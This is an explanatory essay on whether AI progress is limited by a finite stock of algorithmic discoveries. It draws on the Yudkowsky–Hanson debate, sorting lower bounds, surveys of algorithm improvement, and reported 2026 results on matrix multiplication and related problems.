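# Whether AI progress is bounded by a finite stock of algorithmic discoveries

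## What the finite-stock argument claims

The finite-stock argument holds that machine learning has a limited number of good ideas left to find, and that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) must slow down as researchers find them. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, and today's leading AI systems are built with it. These systems have improved because of more and faster chips, more and better data, and better methods, which are the ideas the argument is about.

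The finite-stock argument matters for forecasts of AI progress. Making and running more chips requires factories and power stations, while a better method lets existing chips do more as soon as somebody writes the code. Predictions of very rapid progress therefore often depend on better methods, and especially on the possibility that AI systems will find improvements to AI and use them to find more. How much progress this could produce depends on how many improvements are left to find.

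### Algorithms, compute and efficiency

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out step by step. In machine learning, the word mostly refers to the method for training a model, including the layout of its network and the rule that changes its internal numbers after each error. Compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train or run a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

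Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to score 40% on a coding test, and a new method needs half as much. The new method has a compute efficiency gain of 2. If a developer trains a model with the new method and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the effective compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to do equally well.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls such a gain a "compute multiplier". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes Amodei as saying in 2025 that AI companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. These gains multiply together, so it takes about thirteen discoveries worth 1.2 each to match one worth 10.

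### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Algorithms produce intelligence. With hardware and data fixed, what a system can do depends on the algorithm it runs.
2. Every task has a best algorithm, which no other algorithm beats on the same hardware and data.
3. Each discovery brings researchers closer to that best algorithm.
4. Later discoveries must therefore bring smaller gains, and at some point there are no more gains to be had.

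An early version of the argument appeared in a reader's reply to *Optimization and the Singularity*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post described intelligence as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, such as the few arrangements of car parts that make a working car. Yudkowsky argued that humans have built up science and technology this way, but the brain that does the inventing has stayed the same. An AI able to rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. Its improvements would make it better at improving itself, and the pace of progress would look nothing like the past.

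The reader thought Yudkowsky had missed something big: "There is such a thing as an optimal algorithm (or process)." The reader's example was sorting a list. Simple methods take about n² steps to sort n items, and good ones take about n log n. For a million items, simple methods take about a trillion steps and good ones about twenty million, or roughly 50,000 times fewer. The reader added that this doesn't mean sorting will one day take constant time, with the same number of steps for a million items as for ten. That is correct, and there is a proof that n log n is about the best possible for methods that work by comparing items.

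The reader also anticipated the obvious objection that human brains may be so inefficient that researchers have barely started toward the optimum. The reader replied that computers already make up for many of the brain's weaknesses, since people narrow a problem down to a nearly optimal solution and machines do the laborious rest of the work. This reply is weak because it doesn't estimate how far researchers still are from the optimum. The reader more or less conceded this, accepting that many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) might remain and objecting only to assuming that they do.

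Yudkowsky's post answers a similar-sounding objection, that each small improvement might demand exponentially more self-rewriting than the one before. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on the human line, and that human intelligence doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. Yudkowsky called this reasoning by analogy, and even taken at face value it concerns how hard improvements are below the human level, while the reader's point was about a limit somewhere above it. One can accept everything Yudkowsky said about evolution and still think the best possible algorithm is only slightly better than the ones people have.

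### Three claims that come apart

The finite-stock argument tends to combine three claims that are easily confused, though none implies the others. The first is that there is a ceiling, a best performance that no algorithm can exceed on a given task with given hardware and data. The second is that a few ideas account for most of the gain from better algorithms. The third is that returns diminish, so each further improvement of a given size takes more research than the last.

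The conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise. If a ceiling exists, gains must eventually stop, but they don't have to shrink first. For example, if the best possible algorithm for some task is 1,000 times as efficient as today's, researchers could reach it through three discoveries that multiply efficiency by 2, then by 5, then by 100. Each gain would be larger than the last, and no further gain would be possible after the third.

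Shrinking gains, for their part, don't imply a ceiling. Suppose the first discovery multiplies efficiency by 1 + 1/1, the next by 1 + 1/2, and discovery number k by 1 + 1/k. The hundredth discovery is worth a mere 1%. But the product is

2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (n + 1)/n = n + 1,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. After n discoveries efficiency has risen by a factor of n + 1, and with enough discoveries it passes any number one cares to name.

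Now suppose discovery number k multiplies efficiency by 1 + 1/2ᵏ, so the factors are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. The supply of discoveries is again infinite, but the total multiplier never passes about 2.4, and the first three discoveries alone bring it to 2.1. The two cases differ because the product grows without limit only if the sum of the added fractions does. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never passes 1. The name "finite stock" is therefore slightly misleading, since even an infinite stock of discoveries can raise efficiency only a little.

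Neither product accounts for how much research each discovery takes. Suppose every discovery in the 1 + 1/k series takes the same amount. Going from an efficiency of 1 to 2 takes one discovery, from 2 to 4 takes two more, and from 4 to 8 takes four more. Each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, so returns diminish. A research field of constant size would make smaller and smaller percentage gains. If the field's output of discoveries doubled every year, efficiency would keep doubling about once a year, and progress would look steady from outside.

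The table sets these series beside a few others. Except in the last row, every discovery costs the same.

| Series of discoveries | Is there a ceiling? | Does a small fraction of them give most of the gain? | Does each further doubling cost more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number k multiplies efficiency by 1 + 1/k | No | Yes: of the first 1,000, the first 100 give a factor of about 100 and the other 900 a factor of about 10 | Yes |
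| Number k multiplies efficiency by 1 + 1/2ᵏ | Yes, about 2.4 | Yes | Yes: a second doubling never comes |
| Ten doublings, then nothing | Yes, 1,024 | No | No, until the stock runs out |
| Nine gains of 1.02, then one of 10, repeated forever | No | Yes | No |
| Doublings forever, each costing twice as much research as the last | No | No | Yes |

### Why finiteness alone proves little

A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs. If each program is scored on some task, at least one must have the highest score, so performance on that task has a ceiling. The second premise is therefore true on any real machine, where a series like 1 + 1/k can't go on forever.

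Little follows from the fact that the stock of possible algorithms is finite. A one-kilobyte program, shorter than this section, consists of 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Almost all of them are useless, and the count doesn't show how good the best one is or how long it would take to find. If the best algorithm for some task were a trillion times as efficient as today's, efficiency could double almost forty times before reaching the limit. At one doubling a year, researchers could go a whole career without noticing that limit. The important quantity is the gap between present methods and the limit, and estimating it requires a different kind of evidence.

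A ceiling is also specific to particular hardware. In Byrnes's example, the ceiling is known exactly, because engineers trying to keep AI chips busy can never use more than 100% of a chip's rated speed. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader listed the share that some large training efforts reached: 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 38 to 43% on 16,000 chips in 2024. Engineers had plenty of useful discoveries to make over those five years, because each bigger cluster of chips brought new communication delays to overcome, but the percentage reflects little of that work. Byrnes seems right to conclude that such work never ends, yet cannot add up to an exponential improvement that continues year after year on the same equipment.

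### A few large insights or many small ones

The best-known dispute about the number of missing ideas began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. They were arguing over whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective from 2023, collects their predictions. Yudkowsky estimated that "about ten" insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and thought that one or two important ones might be enough. Hanson held that most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users supplies over time.

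Hanson accepted that large insights exist, and he expected the sizes of insights to follow something like a power law, with many small values and a few very large ones. Whether the few largest insights or the many small ones make up most of the total depends on how steeply the distribution falls off, with a slower falloff giving more weight to the largest.

The retrospective tentatively sides with Hanson on the path AI has taken so far. Its main evidence is a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who attributed the advance from the language model GPT-3 to its successor GPT-4 to a hundred little things. However, both models rest on the Transformer, a 2017 network design whose central idea is simple, and GPT-4 also used far more compute. Nobody has a rule for what counts as one insight either, so a single gain of 4 could equally be counted as two gains of 2. The total gain is a better thing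 to argue about because it doesn't depend on how one counts insights.

The two also differed over hardware. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. If so, the best possible algorithms for such machines are vastly better than any that people have written for them. Yudkowsky thought that few ideas were missing and that this ceiling on performance was very high, so he expected an intelligence explosion. A believer in the finite-stock argument can agree that few ideas are missing but expect stagnation, on the assumption that researchers have already found most of the ideas that exist.

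Hanson expected the abilities of future AI to come mainly from accumulated knowledge and computing resources. According to the retrospective, events bore this out, since progress from 2012 onwards depended heavily on the growth of compute. That account of what drove progress is hard to dispute, but it is weak evidence about whether a finite stock of algorithmic discoveries limits AI, because developers buy whichever improvement is cheapest, and for a decade that was often more chips. Yudkowsky later blamed the reliance on compute on the limits of human researchers. The record doesn't support that explanation, but can't refute it.

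Yudkowsky came to put less weight on the number of insights than on what they yield. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes up the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine could design a smarter machine, which could design a smarter one still. Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on reinvesting intelligence in this way, which depend on how much effort each further gain takes.

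### How quickly researchers reach the ceiling

Byrnes describes a related split between two schools of thought. According to one, people who set out to do something in machine learning very quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing it with the hardware and data they have. According to the other, a very large collection of improvements, together worth orders of magnitude, remains to be found, and finding them will take many thousands of person-years.

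Byrnes loosely connects the quick-ceiling view with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a concrete version of it in 2018. Christiano imagined giving twenty good graduate students from 1990 the software tools, hardware and data of 2017, but none of the AI research done after 1990. He thought it plausible that within three years they would almost match the best results of 2017 in two main branches of machine learning. That would take sixty person-years of work, compared with the many thousands that the other school expects.

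Byrnes leans towards the quick-ceiling view but leaves room for paradigm shifts, in which researchers switch to a different method instead of refining the current one. He supports the quick-ceiling view with the history of language models. Excluding the Transformer and one correction to how developers sized their models, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm raised training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026. He considers this weak evidence and says he is not an expert in training language models.

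Byrnes also excludes better data and newer kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, from that figure and puts each in a separate category. One reader objected that this kind of training gave models abilities in mathematics and programming that had been far out of reach. The reader also argued that it is an efficiency gain like any other, because a small model trained this way can match a larger one trained without it. The ceiling looks close if only "doing the same thing more efficiently" counts, but further away if the definition includes everything that makes a model more useful for the same compute.

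Progress can be fast even if its limit is near. Another reader took the small gains as a sign that improvements in software alone would soon level off, which would delay any runaway growth in AI abilities. Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, and if researchers quickly get close to the limits of any new method, that AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a short time. The two views are compatible, since the reader is talking about how much the present kind of AI can still improve, and Byrnes is talking about how fast researchers will find the improvements available in the next kind.

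## Sorting and other problems with a proven best algorithm

Nobody knows how much better machine learning methods can get. For some older problems in computer science, though, researchers have proved that no method can do much better than the ones already in use. The best-known case is sorting a list, the example in the reader's reply to Yudkowsky. The proof is short and shows what kind of knowledge the finite-stock argument would require.

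### The sorting bound

Suppose a program has to sort n different items, and can get information about them only by comparing two at a time to see which is smaller. The items could start in any of n! orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1. Three items have 6 possible orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. To sort correctly, the program has to determine which order the items started in, since each one requires a different rearrangement.

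Every comparison has two possible answers, and each remaining order fits only one of them, so in the worst case at least half of the orders remain. After k comparisons, at least n!/2ᵏ orders may remain, and the program can't stop until there is only one. So 2ᵏ must be at least n!, which means k must be at least log₂(n!). With three items, two comparisons can distinguish at most four of the six possible orders, so a third comparison is necessary.

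A result like this is called a lower bound, meaning a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. For long lists, log₂(n!) is roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n, which gives the n log n in the reader's example.

For 1,000 items, log₂(n!) is about 8,529.4, so every method needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. Merging m items takes at most m − 1 comparisons, so all the merges together take at most 8,977. A better method could save at most 447 comparisons, or about 5%. For a million items, it could save at most about 2.4%.

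| Method | Most comparisons needed for 1,000 items | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair | 499,500 | 59 |
| Merge sort | 8,977 | 1.05 |
| Ford–Johnson | 8,641 | 1.01 |
| Lower bound | 8,530 | 1 |

The Ford–Johnson method, from 1959, sorts half of the items first and then inserts the others among them, finding each one's place by repeated halving (*On the Average Case of MergeInsertion*, 2019). It gets very close to the bound but isn't always the best possible method. *Improved Average Complexity for Comparison-Based Sorting* (2017) gives 47 items as a case where another method does better.

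The bound is sometimes slightly too low. For 16 items it is 45 comparisons, but *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proved that the true minimum is 46. That work completed the list of exact minimums up to 22 items, more than sixty years after Ford and Johnson. So even for sorting, researchers don't know the best algorithm for most list lengths, though they know that finding it would hardly matter.

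### What the bound leaves open

The bound doesn't apply to a program that can read the items as well as compare them. To sort a million six-digit numbers, radix sort deals them into ten piles by their last digit, gathers up the piles in order, and does the same with each digit to the left. This takes six passes, or six million placements, while any method based on comparisons needs at least 18 million comparisons. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because a placement and a comparison take different amounts of time, but the number of placements grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Longer numbers need more passes, and radix sort can't sort items that have no digits, such as wines that a taster can only compare in pairs.

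Proving limits for programs that can use any operation is much harder. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved one for a problem closely related to sorting, deciding whether all the items in a list are different. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the bound applies to Boolean circuits, which work on single bits, and was the first for a problem of this kind to grow faster than the length of the list. It also applies to sorting, because sorting puts equal items next to each other, where a quick check finds them. Radix sort doesn't contradict the bound, because placing one number takes many operations on single bits.

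Counting comparisons also ignores much of what a real processor does. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind used a learning system called AlphaDev to write sorting routines for very short lists, one processor instruction at a time. The task was set up as a single-player game in which each move added an instruction and AlphaDev earned a reward for programs that were correct and fast. Its routine for three items used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human-written one, and its routine for five items used 42, compared with 46. One trick used the fact that an earlier comparison had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the smallest of A, B and C was the smaller of A and B.

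DeepMind's new routines went into a standard C++ library that millions of people use. They made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The small gain on long lists is about what one would expect if existing algorithms were already close to a proven limit.

After searching through roughly 10³² programs, Mankowitz and colleagues also concluded that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three items. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, soon published one with 14 instructions and another with 15. The 14-instruction program repeats part of its code in a loop, and the 15-instruction program looks up the right positions in a small table. Neri also wrote a plain version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but ran 6 to 29% faster in tests.

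The original limit seems correct for the small set of instructions AlphaDev could use. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, searched a similar set on an ordinary notebook computer. They found a minimum of 11 instructions for three items, or 17 counting the six that fetch the items and put them back. For four items, they proved a minimum of 20 by ruling out every 19-instruction program. Neri's programs are shorter because they use instructions outside this set.

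The sorting bound is also for the worst case, and many real lists are easier to sort. If 999 items are already in order and one new item arrives, it could go in any of 1,000 places. The halving argument then gives a minimum of only ten comparisons, and ten are enough. A lower bound holds only for a specified problem, measure of work and kind of machine, and changing any of these may change the bound a lot.

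### How 113 problems improved

Sorting might be unusual, so a larger sample is useful. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of 113 problems. They used the courses of 20 leading computer science departments to choose 11 subfields, then took one prominent textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books. A problem qualified if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper dealt with it directly. They call all the algorithms for one problem a family.

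They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps on worst-case inputs grew more slowly with input size, for example as n log n instead of n², so AlphaDev's savings wouldn't qualify. The average family had eight algorithms, of which only one or two counted as improvements on earlier ones.

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The first algorithms for those 14% took exponential time, meaning that each addition to the input multiplies the work, but somebody later found algorithms that take polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. No plausible improvement in chips would make an exponential algorithm practical for large inputs. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares exponential problems to guessing the combination of a lock, where one dial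 is easy, four are a nuisance, and fifty are practically impossible.

Sherry and Thompson also compared how fast 110 of the 113 families improved with how fast computer chips improved on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017. For inputs of a thousand items, 18% of families improved faster than chips. The share was 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion. It rises with input size because an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly saves more time on larger inputs.

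Unlike chips, which got faster fairly smoothly, algorithms improved in rare jumps. One example is the problem of finding the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Others soon followed that took n² steps, then n log n, and in 1982 n. On a list of a million numbers, these three discoveries reduced the work by factors of about 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20. The growth rate could then fall no further, because any method has to read the whole list. This history fits the finite-stock argument well, since each gain was smaller than the one before and within five years none were left.

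Progress across all the families has slowed since the 1970s. About a third of the known families improved in that decade, compared with 7% in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson offer several possible reasons. Some algorithms may already be as good as possible, which would be a ceiling. The remaining discoveries may be harder to find, which would be diminishing returns. Or researchers may have moved on to algorithms that give approximate answers, in which case the slowdown is weak evidence of how much was left to discover.

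### How many problems are close to their limit

Emily Liu, a student of Thompson's at MIT, tested the first of these explanations in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021). For each of the 113 families, Liu searched the literature for the best lower bound and compared it with the best known algorithm. The algorithm counts as optimal if the two grow at the same rate, so that the ratio between them stays below some fixed number. 64% of the families have an optimal algorithm. Another 15% have one that Liu calls close to optimal, because the ratio grows with the input size n, but more slowly than n itself.

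One of the optimal families concerns multiplying a chain of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Grouping the multiplications differently changes the amount of work but not the result. In Liu's example, with tables of 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4, starting with the first pair takes 432 multiplications in total and starting with the last pair takes 280. Trying every grouping takes exponential time. A method from 1973 finds the best one in n³ steps for a chain of n tables, and another from the early 1980s takes n log n. In the 1990s researchers proved a matching lower bound, which ended the search for a lower growth rate.

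Liu's results support the idea that ceilings explain part of the slowdown. But "close" is defined loosely here. A method counts as close even if it takes √n times as many steps as the lower bound, which leaves room for a 1,000-fold improvement on an input of size one million. Matrix multiplication also met this definition, and an AI system found a faster method for it in 2026.

Many of the optimal cases are also fairly easy. Among polynomial-time problems, Liu found 50 optimal families, 32 of which take about n steps. The lower bound for such a problem is often just the time it takes to read the input. This limit is real, but researchers can reach it without understanding the problem deeply. It is hard to see why training an AI system should resemble these cases.

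Liu classified 22 families as having both an exponential best method and an exponential lower bound, and counted these bounds as tight, meaning that the best algorithm already matches them. But exponential methods can differ greatly in speed. Replacing a method that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes 1.5ⁿ would cut the number of steps for an input of size 100 by a factor of about three trillion, and Liu's classification wouldn't change. Sherry and Thompson likewise recorded no improvement when one exponential method replaced another, reasoning that large inputs remain out of reach either way. Some of the families that "hardly improved" may therefore have improved a great deal for smaller inputs.

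Liu acknowledges that the sample is also biased. Problems get into textbooks partly because researchers have studied them thoroughly, so textbook problems are more likely than others to have a known limit.

### Limits that rested on a conjecture

About 15% of Liu's lower bounds depend on unproven assumptions. This seemed harmless in 2021 because nearly all experts believed the assumptions, but one has since turned out to be false.

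Satisfiability is the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a list of conditions holds. It is called k-SAT when each condition involves at most k variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) sets out two famous conjectures about how much faster a method can be. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, as k grows, even the best method needs nearly as many steps as trying every combination.

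In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false, which gave *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) its title. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is also false, because it implies ETH.

One of the bounds Liu based on the strong version was for sequence alignment, which means finding the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. For example, PREDICTION becomes PREDILECTION with two insertions. Biologists use the same computation to compare DNA. The usual method takes about n² steps, and in 2015 two teams showed that a much faster one would contradict the strong hypothesis, so Liu classed the problem as solved. Without the hypothesis, the best bound on Liu's list is n log n. For strings of a million letters, n² is about 50,000 times larger. The reason for ruling out a much faster method has gone, though such a method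 may still not exist.

The same discovery directly gave faster methods for other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. Vertex cover now has an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. It was one of Liu's 22 exponential families and would still count as tight today, because Liu's "exponential" category includes everything that grows faster than a polynomial.

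In the same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved another widely believed limit, this time for the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes n² steps, and experts thought no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* lowers it to 1.9992, building on a proof by an Anthropic model. The paper also improves on the textbook method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, a problem that is one of the 113 families.

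These first gains were tiny in practice. With a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the work by about 1%, even if each step takes no longer than before. But once people knew the limit wasn't real, they found more improvements. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a computer-checked proof from 11 October that lowers the exponent to 1.962, which would reduce the work for a million numbers by a factor of about 1.7.

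The reasons for believing in the old limit look thin now. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reproduces a draft from two years earlier. The draft's only support for the limit is the author's opinion and the fact that many people had worked on 3SUM without beating n², which the author admits isn't mathematical evidence. Arguments that AI is running out of ideas are often of this kind. A long period without a better method may mean that there is none, or that nobody has had the right idea yet, and only a proof can settle which.

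### How far the comparison with AI goes

A defender of the finite-stock argument can still make a good case from these surveys. Training a model is a computation like any other. On the problems they studied closely, researchers typically found one or two real improvements, each a large jump. Many problem families reached a limit that has been proven without relying on any conjecture. Machine learning has attracted far more people and money than most of the 113 problems did. If it is like them, its big jumps may already be over, and future work may look more like AlphaDev's 1.7% improvement on long lists.

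Every problem in the two surveys has an exact statement and an exact answer. A list, for example, is either sorted or not. This exactness made the proof possible, because one can count the orders that a sorting program has to tell apart. Tasks like writing good software or answering questions well have no such list of cases to count, and a better answer is nearly always conceivable.

Sherry and Thompson deliberately excluded such problems, including finding the parts of an image that might be edges, a typical machine learning task. They also excluded algorithms that give approximate answers and did not count speedups from spreading work over many processors, although today's AI depends on both. One of their 11 subfields was machine learning and statistics, but they sampled only problems with exact solutions. The surveys are therefore good evidence that ceilings are common among exact problems,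 but weak evidence about AI.

Theorists can state a learning problem precisely enough to prove bounds on it, but those bounds hold only for the problem as stated. Sorting by digits avoids the comparison bound because it uses information that comparisons don't provide. AI developers routinely change the problem too, when they switch to different data, give a model new tools or train it towards a different goal, and a bound for the old task may not apply to the new one.

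## Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

Methods for multiplying large matrices hardly improved between 1990 and early 2026. Within two months, an OpenAI model then found a much better method and proved that its growth rate is the lowest possible. The same model family settled a similar question about the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals. Both problems had looked nearly exhausted, so they are a good test of whether a long slowdown means that few discoveries remain. Matrix multiplication also matters directly to AI because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network.

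### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices computes each entry of the product by multiplying the matching numbers in a row of the first and a column of the second, then adding the results. That takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in total. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega), is the smallest power of n that any method can achieve, up to an arbitrarily small margin. It is at most 3, because the textbook method achieves that, and at least 2, because every method has to produce n² numbers.

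In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that ω is less than 3. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The textbook method uses eight multiplications, two for each entry. Strassen used seven:

p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
p₂ = (c + d)e
p₃ = a(f − h)
p₄ = d(g − e)
p₅ = (a + b)h
p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right entry should be af + bh, which equals p₃ + p₅ because the two ah terms cancel. The bottom left entry is p₂ + p₄. The saving comes from reusing these products in the other two entries. The top left is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, and the bottom right is p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆.

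The saving of one multiplication in eight compounds for larger matrices, because the letters can also stand for blocks of numbers. A 4 × 4 matrix splits into four 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying two such matrices takes seven block multiplications. Each of those takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64. Every doubling of n multiplies the count by 7 instead of 8, so the count grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81. For n = 1,024, that means 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The method needs more additions, but they don't affect the exponent, because adding large blocks is much less work than multiplying them.

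### Decades of tiny gains

Later researchers looked for better identities of the same kind, and by 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached an exponent of 2.376. The table shows the main records, with the value of n^ω for matrices with a million rows. These values ignore constant factors, so they are not real operation counts.

| Date | Exponent | n^ω for n = 1 million, in trillions |
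|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 70,000 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 179 |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 169.1 |
| Early 2026 | 2.3712 | 168.7 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 32 |

From 1990 until early 2026, the exponent fell by only 0.0043. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes one record from that period, which lowered the exponent by about four millionths. The improvements all refined the laser method, which combines many copies of Coppersmith and Winograd's identity and then discards pieces until the remaining matrix products are independent.

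Specialists knew that this technique had little room left for improvement. Quanta Magazine described the 2021 record as the end of the line for it. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who set that record, had proved limits in 2018 on all the approaches known at the time, as *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018) discusses. Whether an unknown approach could go much further was a matter of opinion, and many experts hoped for an exponent of 2.

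### The jump to 9/4

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that the proof used a completely different approach from those behind the earlier records. It starts from multiplying polynomials, which are expressions like 2 + 3z + z².

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains the central trick. Suppose one has to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and P₃. Multiply A by the two differences P₁ − zP₂ and P₂ − zP₃ instead, then multiply the second result by z and add it to the first:

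(AP₁ − zAP₂) + z(AP₂ − zAP₃) = AP₁ − z²AP₃.

The middle terms cancel. With enough polynomials in the chain, the two remaining pieces lie too far apart to overlap. One can then read off AP₁ and compute the other products from it in turn, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. But each difference is slightly longer than the original polynomials, and the extra length cancels out the saving. OpenAI's model found that part of one more product fits into the empty gap between the two pieces without making anything longer. Now c multiplications give c + 2 products, one of them partial, and repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain.

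Pass turns this into a rule for large blocks, like Strassen's seven products for 2 × 2 blocks. For any chain length c, the method can reach every exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the old record, and with c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4.

The laser method keeps at most one block for each shared variable. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's construction keeps all of them but needs five times as many copies. OpenAI's 13-page proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one, while Pass's version constructs them explicitly and uses only integers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning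 any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

### The proof that 9/4 is the limit

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof works by contradiction. If some method had a lower exponent, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate lower bound allows.

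The paper also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. Any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,024 that is about 3 million, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. For 2 × 2 matrices the bound is only 3, although the true minimum is 7. So although the exponent is known exactly, the best method for a given size usually isn't.

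OpenAI formalised the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The formal version establishes an exponent of 9/4 over every field for methods that add, subtract and multiply but don't divide. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The formal version also leaves out the bound for each size. The proofs by Pass and by Doğan and colleagues cover the faster method but not the lower bound.

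Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound more shocking. Aaronson had never expected a proof that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Before November, the best lower bounds were fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which do not rule out ω = 2.

### The Fourier transform

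The Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and computes how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Every output depends on every sample, so the direct method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), published by James Cooley and John Tukey in 1965, transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately and combines the two halves in about n steps. It splits each half the same way, so there are about log₂ n rounds and n log₂ n steps in total. For a million samples, the FFT takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

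For the next six decades researchers improved only the constant factor. A 1968 record for the lowest exact operation count stood until a group led by James Van Buskirk reduced the count by about 6%. Johnson and Frigo, in *A modified split-radix FFT with reduced arithmetic complexity*, then found a simple method that matched the new count.

Several proofs that seemed to support n log n as the limit applied only to restricted kinds of methods. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 bound, for example, assumes that a method never multiplies by a constant larger than one in absolute value (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). Later bounds apply only to computations with a restricted structure or limited sensitivity to rounding errors. The sorting bound also applies only to a restricted kind of method.

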